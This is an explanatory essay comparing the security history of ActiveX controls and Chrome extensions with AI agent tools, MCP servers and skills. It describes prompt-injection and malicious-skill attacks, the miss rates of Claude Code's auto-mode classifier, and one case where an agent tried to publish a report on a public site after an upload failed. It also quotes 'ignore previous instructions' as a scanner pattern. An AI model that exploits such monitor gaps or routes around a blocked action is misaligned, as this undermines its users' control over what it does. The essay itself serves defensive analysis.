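The closest counterpart to site locking is in WebMCP, an experimental Chrome feature that lets web pages offer tools to agents in the browser. A site can name which other sites may use a tool, but this doesn't restrict what the agent has read before it calls the tool.

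It can also be hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. The host's log records which tool the model called, but not which text led the model to call it. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) notes that a security team can see a skill load and later see that a file is gone, but cannot trace the deletion to a particular instruction. An investigator with a copy of a web page could at least read the calls in its script.

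### Risky combinations of tools

A tool that searches a user's email is much less dangerous if the agent cannot send anything out. Willison calls the combination that makes data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers conclude that risk is a property of the whole session rather than any single server, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. They cite a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, an ordinary calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. *MCP Poses Security Risks* similarly reports, from an assessment of more than 280 popular servers, that vulnerabilities rose rapidly as a system used more servers.

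Noma Security, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills in 2026. According to Help Net Security, Noma found that half of the servers able to communicate externally also took in untrusted content and had access to sensitive data. A user who installs one of these servers has all three parts of the trifecta without installing anything else. One popular server in four allowed arbitrary code execution. Security Boulevard reports that Noma also found high-risk capabilities in 76 per cent of the servers in organisations and at least one risky characteristic in 62 per cent of popular skills. The most common risk was the ability to change data or settings, found in 60 per cent of servers and 57 per cent of skills.

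These percentages are not comparable to Dranzer's, because Dranzer counted controls that failed a test, whereas Noma counted capabilities, using its own list of eight risky categories. A file-editing server must be able to change files, so it would count as risky even if its code were flawless. The figures do suggest that an attacker who gets hostile text in front of a model will often find that the model has access to a useful tool.

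Noma also criticises Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a rule of thumb that allows an agent at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Noma objects that two can be enough for serious damage. For example, an agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files could cause such damage without access to secrets.

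### Tool annotations and the ActiveX marks

Since March 2025, MCP has also let server authors label their own tools with *annotations*. Four of these are yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether any changes it makes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. Hosts mostly use them to determine when to require the user's confirmation. For example, a host might let a read-only tool run without confirmation but show a warning before a destructive one.

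Tool annotations closely resemble the ActiveX marks. In both, the author makes the declaration, and a missing one is treated as the worst case, so a host should assume that an unannotated tool can make destructive changes. The maintainers repeat Microsoft's admission almost word for word: "An untrusted server can lie."

Internet Explorer accepted a control's safety mark regardless of who had written the control. By contrast, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), which introduced annotations, already contained this warning. The protocol's developer reference, *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that a host should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

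When reviewers discussed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked what the hints were for, and Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore hints from untrusted servers entirely. The maintainers settled on letting each host decide how much weight to give them. They report that in practice most hosts treat installation as the sign of trust. A user who installs a server has then in effect accepted its author's claims, which is similar to how Internet Explorer treated installed controls.

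Even when true, a "read-only" annotation guarantees less than ActiveX's "safe for scripting" mark did. The mark was a claim that no script could use the control to do harm, while "read-only" describes only what the tool itself does. An email search tool can be read-only and still supply the private data for a theft. An author can at least be reasonably sure of the narrower claim, since it is far easier to know whether a tool writes files than to foresee every hostile script.

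Some proposed annotations would deal with repurposing more directly. A label could mark tools whose output may contain untrusted text, and after calling one, the host could require approval for any action that might send data out. WebMCP already has such a label. In MCP the idea is still only proposed, and the protocol's annotations group counts six separate proposals. The labels would not help the model resist an injection, and the maintainers say that anyone who needs a guarantee should use sandboxing or network controls.

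For the tools an agent can still call, the July specification relies largely on the user. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that hosts show the user what a tool is about to receive before calling it. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to see such confirmations as friction.

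## What users were asked, and how they answered

Internet Explorer also left the final decision to the user, in a dialog it showed before installing a signed control. Microsoft defended this in its Authenticode FAQ, arguing that users relied on their own judgment and that the certificate gave them facts on which to base the decision. Anyone who knew nothing about the program or the site could decline.

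However, users could not tell from a publisher's name what the control would do. A yes was permanent, but users who said no were asked again the next time a page requested the control.

### The "always trust" box

The checkbox that turned off future prompts was labeled "Always trust content from", followed by the publisher's name. *Yet another reason to install SP2* (Bott, 2005) calls the "trust content" wording confusing. "Content" could mean articles or pictures, but the user was agreeing to install software.

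According to Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Untrusted Publishers Mitigations*, users could not refuse a publisher permanently, and many installed software just to stop the prompts. Some pages exploited this by repeating the prompt for the same ActiveX control until the visitor gave in. Some publishers also put marketing text or a whole licence agreement in the dialog.

### The Information Bar

Microsoft reworked the dialog in Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004. According to Microsoft's *IE in XP SP2 (Part 1)* (2004), many people had found the old dialog difficult to understand. The new version let users choose never to install software from a given publisher. It put this option, and the existing one to always install a publisher's software, behind a "More Options" button. Internet Explorer also prompted only once per control per page and cut off long names with an ellipsis.

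The larger change was that most users would see the dialog only if they asked for it. When a page tried to install a control, Internet Explorer blocked the attempt and displayed a strip, the Information Bar, between the toolbar and the page. Its text named the control and the publisher and told the user to click there to install (Andersen and Abella 2004, *Part 5*). Clicking opened a menu with two entries, one to install the control and one labeled "What's the risk?" If the user chose to install, the browser reloaded the page and only then showed the dialog.

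The old dialog was *modal*, meaning that users had to answer it before doing anything else in the browser window. Someone who had come to read the page wanted the dialog gone, and clicking yes did that at least as well as clicking no. With the bar, a user who did nothing had in effect declined. Microsoft's *IE in XP SP2 (Part 2)*, by a developer of the browser, gives three reasons for the change: a slip of the mouse could install spyware, friends and family who shared the computer might not know to refuse, and malicious pages bombarded visitors with prompts. Andersen and Abella also expected fewer accidental installations, though they based this on the design and did not measure it.

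A passive notice is also easy to miss. Microsoft later added a dialog that opened the first time the bar appeared, partly because screen reader users might not otherwise learn that the browser had blocked something. Some websites that depended on controls adapted by sending visitors to a separate page that explained how to install them, and a dishonest site could presumably coach its visitors through the extra clicks in the same way.

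Two groups of controls bypassed the bar. A newer version of an installed control went straight to the dialog if the same publisher had signed it, because upgrades often contained security fixes. Controls from publishers the user had marked as always trusted installed as before, even if the user had ticked that box years earlier, perhaps to make a prompt go away.

### ActiveX Opt-In

The Information Bar dealt with new downloads, but many controls had come with Windows, the computer or other software, and users had never chosen to make them available to web pages. Internet Explorer 7 (2006) turned most of these controls off.

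*ActiveX Security* (Cohen and Franco, 2006) describes the feature, called ActiveX Opt-In. When a page called a disabled control, the Information Bar showed the names of the control and its publisher and invited the user to click "if you trust the website and the add-on". The user then had to select "Run ActiveX Control" and confirm in a second dialog. The feature covered ordinary internet sites but not, by default, a company's internal network or sites on the user's trusted list. It also left enabled any controls that the user had run in Internet Explorer before upgrading or downloaded through the new version.

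*A Slow Death for ActiveX?*, published in eWeek, objected that Opt-In would force many users to make security decisions and discourage developers from using ActiveX. The first complaint is fair as far as the prompt's wording goes, because few people could judge whether an unfamiliar add-on deserved trust. However, they did not have to. Opt-In protected people mainly by keeping such controls off by default. If a hostile page called an obscure control from a printer's software, the visitor had no reason to want it and could carry on reading without it.

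Controls on a pre-approved list were exempt, and the rules for that list resembled the old "safe for scripting" mark. A vendor added its own control by writing the class ID to the Windows registry, and in doing so certified that it had followed secure development practices and knew of no vulnerabilities. Microsoft reserved the right to remove a control that turned out to be dangerous. It also warned vendors that being on the list would attract security researchers, and that any flaw they found would expose far more users.

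### The 2005 spyware crawl

*A Crawler-based Study of Spyware on the Web*, by Moshchuk, Bragin and colleagues at the University of Washington, gives some idea of how much depended on the user's answer. In May 2005 the group crawled 18 million web addresses and found 21,200 executable files. They installed each file on a fresh virtual machine, using a tool that clicked buttons such as "next" and "I agree", and then scanned the machine with the anti-spyware program AdAware. They found spyware in 13.4 per cent of the files.

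That figure covers programs that people would choose to download. To study *drive-by downloads*, where visiting a page is enough to trigger an installation, the group loaded a separate sample of 45,000 pages in Internet Explorer 6. They ran the test twice, first with the browser set to accept every security prompt and then with it set to refuse them all. Any infection under the second setting meant that the page had exploited a flaw to install software without permission. In October they repeated the test on the same pages and on a new sample of the same size.

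| Pages tested | Infected the accepting browser | Infected the refusing browser |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | 2,675 (5.9%) | 690 (1.5%) |
| October 2005, same pages | 1,548 (3.4%) | 37 (0.1%) |
| October 2005, new pages | 186 (0.4%) | 92 (0.2%) |

In May, refusing would have prevented roughly three-quarters of the infections. Much of that difference came from 11 domains offering pirated software, which accounted for 1,451 of the 2,675 pages. Only two pages in that category infected the browser that refused. On games sites, refusing made no difference.

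The second row of the table shows how the attacks changed, because the test browser stayed the same. By October, attacks through browser flaws had almost disappeared from these pages. Attacks that needed the user's consent had lasted much better, with the number of pages that infected a browser that accepted prompts falling by only about two-fifths.

Spyware also reached users through Firefox, which did not support ActiveX. Of another 45,000 pages, 36 installed spyware through Firefox, and all of them needed the user's consent. They used a signed Java applet, which could leave its sandbox if the user agreed to trust the signature. A script on these pages checked the visitor's browser, then tried an ActiveX attack on Internet Explorer or the applet on other browsers.

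Between May and October, the share of pages with drive-by attacks fell from 5.9 to 0.4 per cent, counting the new sample. Moshchuk and colleagues found it hard to attribute the decline to one cause, but suggested wider use of anti-spyware tools, automatic patching and civil lawsuits against spyware distributors as possible causes. Alex Eckelberry, president of the security firm Sunbelt Software, was more confident in ESJ's *Crawling the Internet to Find and Stop Spyware*, crediting lawsuits, Service Pack 2 and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission.

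The crawl does not show whether the Information Bar helped, because the group deliberately tested Windows XP without any service pack, which lacked the bar. The bar could have affected the results only indirectly, if distributors gave up on ActiveX prompts once fewer visitors accepted them. The fall in infected executables to 5.5 per cent can be explained by one screensaver site, which had cut its infected files from 1,776 to 503.

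### How people answer coding agents

The crawl used a browser that always accepts, which is a worst case, so it could not show how often real users accept. Claude Code provides better data on real users because, until August 2026, it asked them by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent.

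If 97 commands in 100 are harmless and useful, an attentive user will approve 97, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts probably concerned routine commands, but points out that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since people may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they see danger in it. But they suggest that the same users think harder about occasional questions on the direction of the work than about repeated requests to approve shell commands.

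Many users had also set the tool to skip the question. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allowed any command and another 43 per cent who allowed an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter has nearly the same effect as allowing any command, because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes for it. At some point, 62 per cent had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. With these settings, as with the box in the ActiveX dialog, one answer from a tired user permits code that has not been written yet.

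Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

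The company was arguing for a change to its own product. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The drop over the session fits habituation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have been the hastier ones. The experiment concerned commands rather than notices about installing a component. People would probably do worse with installation notices, because a developer can read a command, while a web user in 1996 could not inspect an ActiveX control.

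### What hosts use instead of prompts

One way to ask users fewer questions is to run commands in a sandbox, which limits the damage a command can do. Anthropic calls its own sandbox safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

Its other replacement, auto mode, leaves the decision to a classifier, a language model that judges shell commands, calls to outside tools and other riskier actions before they run. Reading files and editing those inside the project do not require this check. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action, and keeps text on a hostile web page from reaching the classifier directly. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful,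 and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same for most of its Claude applications.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer route. As with the Information Bar, the block doesn't interrupt the user, who sees prompts again only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. But a web page that couldn't install its control went without it, whereas an agent tries something else, which may be worse. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

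Auto mode also treats old permissions more strictly than Service Pack 2 did. It suspends rules that allow all shell commands or any use of a particular interpreter, because they would let the agent skip the classifier.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human approval would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic found a smaller advantage for auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

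OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on both products. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The Codex results are better evidence for automatic review, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review.

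Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely, but notes that auto mode let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, where an attacker is actively looking for the commands that get through.

### Decisions only the user can make

The experiment used commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted. In ordinary work, whether a command is right can depend on what the user meant, and the classifier does worse in such cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed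 to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

The best argument for keeping some prompts is that only the user can answer certain questions, such as which of two similarly named jobs to cancel or whether a report is confidential. Microsoft's appeal to the user's judgment makes sense for such questions. It made much less sense for an ActiveX control from an unfamiliar company, when the user had only a name to judge by. An agent's user faces the same difficulty when deciding whether to trust the author of an MCP server.

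Even a question that users can answer loses its value if they are asked too often. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype that divided approvals in a similar way, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. A small model approved the routine 90 per cent of Claude Code's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack.

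## How browser extensions came to declare and limit their powers

A host can spare the user many of these questions by limiting in advance what a component can do. Internet Explorer could not do this for native ActiveX controls, and Firefox's extension system was at first much the same. Firefox extensions ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read and write any file and start other programs. A hostile website that exploited a bug in an extension gained the same powers.

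Firefox also did not separate extensions from one another. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2017) showed that this allowed stealthy attacks, in which a malicious extension reuses the functions of others on the same machine. The malicious extension can contain little that looks dangerous, because it uses another extension's code to cause harm.

### The design Chrome adopted

*Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Felt and colleagues, 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 22 of them (88 per cent) needed less than the full set of privileges Firefox gave them. But 76 per cent used programming interfaces more powerful than their work required, which made it hard for Firefox to remove the excess privileges without breaking the extensions.

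They therefore proposed a new extension system, which Google adopted for Chrome. It had three main elements:

- *Least privilege.* An extension gets only the powers that its developer lists in the manifest. It must list "bookmarks", for example, before it can read the user's bookmarks.
- *Privilege separation.* Chrome splits each extension into content scripts, which read and change web pages, and a core, which never touches pages directly. Only the core can use the permissions. The two run in separate processes and communicate by passing messages.
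- *Isolation from the page.* A content script and the page's own scripts work on the same page but keep their functions and variables in separate memory. Aaron Boodman, a co-author of the design, explains in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions* (2010) that each program can see the changes others make to the page, but programs cannot exchange references to each other's objects.

A dictionary extension, for example, might define any word the user double-clicks. Its content script detects the word and sends it to the core, which requests the definition from a server. To abuse the extension's permissions, a hostile page would first have to break into the content script, despite the isolation, and then send the core a message that made it do something harmful. Even if it succeeded, the page would gain only the powers declared in the manifest.

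Chrome's extension security design was meant for honest developers who make mistakes. In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) say that malicious extensions need completely different measures, such as warnings, security scans of the store and user ratings.

### How the design performed

In 2011, Carlini, Felt and Wagner reviewed 100 extensions from Chrome's official directory, the 50 most popular and 50 chosen at random. They tried each extension, watched its network traffic, read its source code and built working attacks to confirm what they found. They left out extensions containing native programs, which none of the three defences covers. Felt had also worked on the 2010 design, so the test was not fully independent, although its results were unflattering to the design.

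The review found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the extensions. Popularity did not predict safety, as 22 of the flawed extensions came from the popular half and 18 from the random half. In 27 extensions, an attacker could take control of the core.

Isolation worked best. Only three extensions had a vulnerable content script, and two of those flaws let an attacker run arbitrary code. The third flaw was in the Google Voice extension, which turned phone numbers on web pages into links. A malicious page could trigger the extension's link and confirmation button to place a call from the user's account without consent.

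Isolation worked so well that privilege separation was rarely needed. Carlini and colleagues found that if isolation had failed in the 61 other extensions with content scripts, privilege separation would still have protected the core in 62 per cent of them. In the rest, developers had let the content script use some or all of the core's powers. AdBlock's content script, for instance, could choose a function for the core to run, so an attacker who controlled the script could have chosen the one that executes any text as code.

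Permissions limited the damage in more than half of the 27 extensions with a vulnerable core. In 12 of them, the worst flaw gave access to every website. In eight it exposed private data such as the browsing history or certain sensitive sites, in three it gave only minor powers, and in four it gave none. Without permissions, all 27 would have exposed everything the browser could do. The developers of these extensions requested no more permissions than other developers did, so developers who wrote insecure code could still declare sensible permissions in the manifest.

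Isolation and separation did not protect against the greatest danger, which was extension cores fetching scripts or data over HTTP, an unencrypted connection. This caused 44 of the 50 vulnerabilities in cores. Someone on the same public Wi-Fi network could replace the scripts or data with their own code. Another five came from page titles and addresses, which the core read from the browser without going through a content script. If the core inserted a page's title into one of its own screens, a script hidden in the title could run with the extension's full permissions.

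Developers could have avoided at least one flaw in each of 31 extensions by following two simple practices: using an encrypted connection where one was available, and inserting outside text as text instead of as HTML, which can contain scripts. Carlini and colleagues concluded that Chrome should make such precautions mandatory. They calculated that banning both scripts fetched over HTTP and scripts written directly into an extension's HTML would have prevented 47 of the 50 core vulnerabilities. The ban on scripts in HTML would have broken 79 of the 100 extensions as written, but developers could have repaired all of them without major changes. Chrome 18 introduced a mandatory policy for extensions that used its new features, partly because of this study.

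### A manifest and what the browser enforces

Suppose a developer writes an extension that looks for a lower price when the user views a product. A short manifest in the current format might read:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Price Finder",
  "version": "1.0",
  "host_permissions": ["*://*/*"],
  "background": { "service_worker": "core.js" },
  "content_scripts": [
    { "matches": ["*://*/*"], "js": ["page.js"] }
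  ]
}
```

The pattern `*://*/*` covers every ordinary web address, so Chrome runs `page.js` in every page the user opens, including a bank statement. The script can read and change whatever the page shows. The background part, `core.js`, can send requests to any site and read the replies. Before installing the extension, Chrome warns the user that the extension can read and change their data on all websites.

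Even so, the extension has less power than an ActiveX control. If `core.js` tries to read the bookmarks, Chrome blocks it because the manifest does not list the bookmarks permission. The extension also cannot search the disk or start another program.

If the tool is only for one shop, the developer can replace both patterns with `https://shop.example/*`. Chrome then never runs `page.js` on the bank's site, and a flaw in the extension no longer exposes the user's bank account.

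The developer could instead remove `host_permissions` and `content_scripts` and ask for the `activeTab` and `scripting` permissions. The extension would then have no access to any page until the user clicked its button. A click would give it access to the current tab until the user moved to another site or closed the tab. This suits a price finder, since the user knows when they are shopping.

Google announced in 2018 that Chrome 70 would let users restrict an extension to chosen sites or make it ask for access to the current page. 3DTested's *Google to Start Locking Down Chrome Extensions* quotes Google as saying that access to websites had led to "a broad range of misuse - both malicious and unintentional" because extensions could read and change data automatically.

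### Why a spy and an ad blocker look alike

None of these limits suits a traditional ad blocker, because ads appear on nearly every site and a blocker that waited for a click on each page would be of little use. The blocker therefore needs the broad pattern in the example above. A spyware extension that copies every page the user reads needs the same pattern, and Chrome shows the same warning for both.

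A permission specifies which data a component can reach, but not what the component will do with it. The browser can check whether `page.js` may read a page, but not whether the script reads it to hide a banner or to sell the contents. Even a user who fully understands the permission warning cannot tell from it which the script will do, so permissions alone are not enough to decide whether to trust the developer.

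### Manifest V3

Google announced changes to Chrome extensions in October 2018. According to gHacks' *Google wants to make Chrome Extensions more secure*, extensions that asked for powerful permissions would face extra review, and Google would closely monitor those that used remotely hosted code. Google also promised a new manifest format with more narrowly defined interfaces. The new format became Manifest V3, and the older one is known as Manifest V2.

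Manifest V3 bans remotely hosted code. Under V2, an extension could download a script from its developer's server and run it, so Google had not necessarily reviewed the code that ran. A V3 extension must include all its code in its package. The rule goes further than the ban Carlini and colleagues had proposed, because it also covers scripts that arrive over an encrypted connection. An extension can still download data, which can change its behaviour.

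The more controversial change was to how extensions block requests. When a page loads, the browser sends separate requests for its images, scripts and advertisements. With V2's Web Request interface, Chrome passed the details of each request to the ad blocker and waited for the blocker's code to allow, change or stop it. With V3's Declarative Net Request interface, the ad blocker gives Chrome a list of rules beforehand, such as "block anything from ads.example". Chrome applies the rules itself and does not have to pass the requests to the blocker.

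Google presented the change as protection for users. *Improving Security and Privacy for Extensions Users* (Cronin, 2019) said Chrome was making ad blockers safer and denied that it was killing them. Google, as quoted in SC Magazine, said the old interface could give an extension the emails, photos and other private information contained in requests, while the new one could block content without access to any of it.

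This argument is sound for honest ad blockers, because a blocker that never sees the user's traffic cannot leak it, even if an attacker takes over the blocker. An extension can also now ask for the power to block requests without asking to read them, which partly solves the problem of the ad blocker and the spy.

But a malicious extension can still ask for the old powers, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that makes the tracker blocker Privacy Badger, objected early on. EFF (2019) noted that V3 removed extensions' power to intervene in requests but still let them observe requests, including which addresses users visited, and read page contents. It expected the change to do little against extensions that collect browsing histories. According to Slashdot, Google told Forbes that the EFF had overlooked the accompanying changes to permissions, and that the two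 together would have prevented such incidents or made them much less serious. The EFF's technology projects director accepted that Google was not killing ad blockers, but said it was killing many other privacy and security extensions and had not justified doing so.

The EFF has the stronger argument on deliberate spying. Users can restrict an extension to certain sites, but spyware presented as a tool for every site can still request access to all of them, and many users will agree. Like the 2010 design, V3's new interface mainly limits the damage from extensions that are flawed but not malicious.

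Ad-blocker developers mostly objected to the loss of flexibility. Under the old system their own code could judge each request, while the new one limits both the kinds of rules they can use and the number. According to Clubic's *Quels sont les navigateurs encore compatibles avec Manifest V2 ?*, Chrome guarantees each extension 30,000 built-in rules, while a typical installation of uBlock Origin, a popular V2 ad blocker, has more than 300,000 filtering rules. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) adds that all of a browser's extensions share a ceiling of 330,000 built-in rules, so running several blockers can leave less room for each. An extension can also add up to 30,000 rules while it is running.

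Raymond Hill, who develops uBlock Origin, proposed narrowing the permissions instead of replacing the interface. In The Register (2019), he argued that extensions should have to ask explicitly for specific capabilities, and that Google could withhold more of the header data attached to requests. Ad blockers could then have kept using their own code to decide what to block, but that code would still have had access to the addresses the user visited.

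Google also argued that the change would improve speed. Ad-blocker developers replied that their extensions were already fast, and *Privacy vs. Profit* cites measurements by Borgolte and Feamster showing that V2 ad blockers did not significantly slow the browser. EFF (2021) also saw a conflict of interest, because Google controls both the dominant browser and one of the largest advertising networks. A conflict of interest is a good reason to scrutinise Google's case, but it does not make the security argument wrong.

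Google relaxed some of the limits after developers complained, and the best-known measurements have not shown the feared collapse of ad blocking. iGuides' *Стала известна судьба блокировщиков рекламы в Chrome* (2026) describes a Goethe University Frankfurt study that found V3 blockers as effective as their V2 versions. In some tests, the V3 blockers stopped an average of 1.8 more trackers per site. That average would not necessarily reflect what advanced users had lost, such as the ability to set their own dynamic filters.

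### Manifest V3 in 2026

The transition took far longer than Google planned. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows that the Chrome Web Store stopped taking new public V2 extensions in January 2022 and Chrome began disabling installed ones for ordinary users in October 2024. From July 2025, users could no longer turn them back on through the normal settings. A hidden setting still let them do so until Chrome 150, which was due on 30 June 2026 according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin and every other Manifest V2*.

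On 31 August 2026, Google removed the remaining V2 extensions, including uBlock Origin, from its store (CyberInsider, 2026). Hill offers a reduced version for V3, uBlock Origin Lite, but says the full extension has no V3 version.

Other browsers vary in their support for V2 extensions. Microsoft has told administrators that they will stop working in Edge too. Firefox supports both formats, still lets extensions evaluate each request, and has announced no date for dropping V2. Brave, which uses the same code as Chrome, has made an exception for four extensions, including uBlock Origin. Users who prefer the older kind of ad blocker can therefore switch browsers, but developers who rely on users switching lose most of their audience.

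### Agent skills compared with browser extensions

The comparison in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (January 2026) suggests that agent skills have few of the protections that extensions acquired over these years. Liu and colleagues set them side by side with plugins for code editors:

| | Browser extensions | Code editor plugins | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Yes | Partial | No |
| Mandatory review | Yes, in Chrome's store | No | No |
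| Permission model | Manifest | Limited | None |
| Code signing | Yes | No | No |
| Vulnerability rate | 5–8% | 5.6% | 26.1% |

The entry for permissions is "None" because Li and colleagues found that the skills specification does not enforce what a skill declares. The same paper prints a sample skill whose header lists permissions to read files and run shell commands, but that list does not restrict the skill. Chrome, by contrast, refuses any call that the manifest does not cover. A skill could list only permission to read files and then also send them to a server, unless the host happened to stop it.

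"No" for the sandbox is too simple, because some hosts do run skills in one.

### How Liu and colleagues measured the 26.1 per cent

Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced the format. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132.

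A scanner then searched each skill's instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or the phrase "ignore previous instructions". A second set of tools looked for problems like hidden text. If either flagged a skill, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessed the whole skill. The first two steps flagged 12,847 skills, and the model confirmed 8,126 of them, or 26.1 per cent of all the skills examined.

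To check the method, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. They agreed with 86.7 per cent of the system's flags, and the system found 82.5 per cent of the skills they considered vulnerable. Results varied somewhat across repeated runs and reworded prompts, so Liu and colleagues put the true rate of vulnerable skills between 23 and 30 per cent.

About half of the skills flagged as vulnerable, or 12.8 per cent of all skills, had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying which version of a software library to use. Another 8.1 per cent had ambiguous features, such as sending data to an outside address, which many useful skills also do. The remaining flagged skills, 5.2 per cent of all skills, had patterns that Liu and colleagues consider likely signs of malice.

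Even that last figure should be treated with caution, because when the group manually reviewed the 87 most dangerous-looking skills, only 23 showed clear signs of malicious intent. Some of the others may have been legitimate tools, since a skill for testing a company's defences has to look for passwords. In a small trial, 18 of 25 skills that the system had flagged with high confidence did behave in an exploitable way.

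The method could also miss prompt injection, which it found in only 0.7 per cent of skills. Liu and colleagues accept that this figure is low partly because manipulation in ordinary language is hard to detect. They also excluded 7,353 skills whose source had been deleted, and malicious skills are probably overrepresented among those.

### Are the rates comparable?

The figures in the table measure different things, so they don't show that skills are three to five times as likely to be vulnerable as browser extensions. Liu and colleagues attribute the 5–8 per cent to a 2022 study by Eriksson, Picazo-Sanchez and Sabelfeld, who looked for specific faults, such as extensions that stole search queries or let a website inject scripts. An extension that merely failed to specify an exact version of a library would not have counted. The 5.6 per cent for code editor plugins is the share that showed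 suspicious behaviour.

A broader definition and closer inspection can also produce a much higher figure for extensions. Carlini and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 40 per cent of the extensions they reviewed by hand, and confirmed each flaw with a working attack. Their result shows that the choice of method can change the figure by more than the gap in the table. It does not show that extensions were worse than skills, because the sample was small and half of it came from the most popular extensions.

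Liu and colleagues call the 26.1 per cent comparable to the result of early studies, in which about 25 per cent of extensions requested dangerous permissions. But requesting a permission is not a vulnerability either. A fair comparison would use the same scanner and the same definition for both kinds of component.

The table's other rows are more informative because they concern how much harm a flaw can do. A flaw in the price-finding extension could expose the user's web pages, while a flaw in a script that a skill runs outside a sandbox could expose every file the user can open. In the study, 40.6 per cent of skills with scripts were flagged for problems, compared with 24.2 per cent of skills with only instructions. That comparison is sounder because the same system examined both groups, though skills with scripts also had more code for it to search for suspicious patterns.

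### Permissions and sandboxes for agents

In December 2025, the security firm Cato Networks showed that a skill for making GIF images could be altered to download and run the MedusaLocker ransomware. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Users approve what a skill appears to do, but their approval covers everything else it does, a problem Liu and colleagues call the *consent gap*.

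An enforced manifest could close much of that gap. A tool for making GIFs needs to read some images, write a file and run its own script, but has no obvious need for internet access. If its manifest listed only those permissions and the host enforced them, the download would fail. If the attacker had requested network access as well, a careful user or reviewer could at least have noticed the odd request. A skill that backs up files to the cloud would be harder to judge, because it needs permission to read private files and send them out, and a skill that steals files needs the same permissions.

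Hosts have so far concentrated on sandboxes instead. Li and colleagues note that Claude Code has added file system and network isolation. The first restricts which folders the agent's commands can access, and the second which servers they can contact. Either one could have limited the ransomware demonstration, but users have to turn the isolation on, and they may loosen it when a task fails.

Unlike extension permissions, these sandboxes usually cover an agent's whole session. Chrome gives each extension its own powers, so installing a price finder does not give a dictionary extension more access. But if the user opens an agent's sandbox to the network for one skill, every other skill in the session can use the network too. The old Firefox extensions had the same weakness. A malicious skill does not need its own code to exploit this, because it can include instructions for the agent to use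 a tool that came with something else.

Text is harder to confine than code. Of the skills that Liu and colleagues studied, 88.5 per cent contained no scripts. For those skills, a host has no code to sandbox and can only limit the agent that reads them. Chrome's most successful defence was separating the page from the extension, but an agent's model reads the user's request, the skill and any outside documents as one body of text. In Li and colleagues' view, MCP preserves part of this separation because the model has to call defined operations with defined inputs. A skill, by contrast, can direct the agent in free prose.

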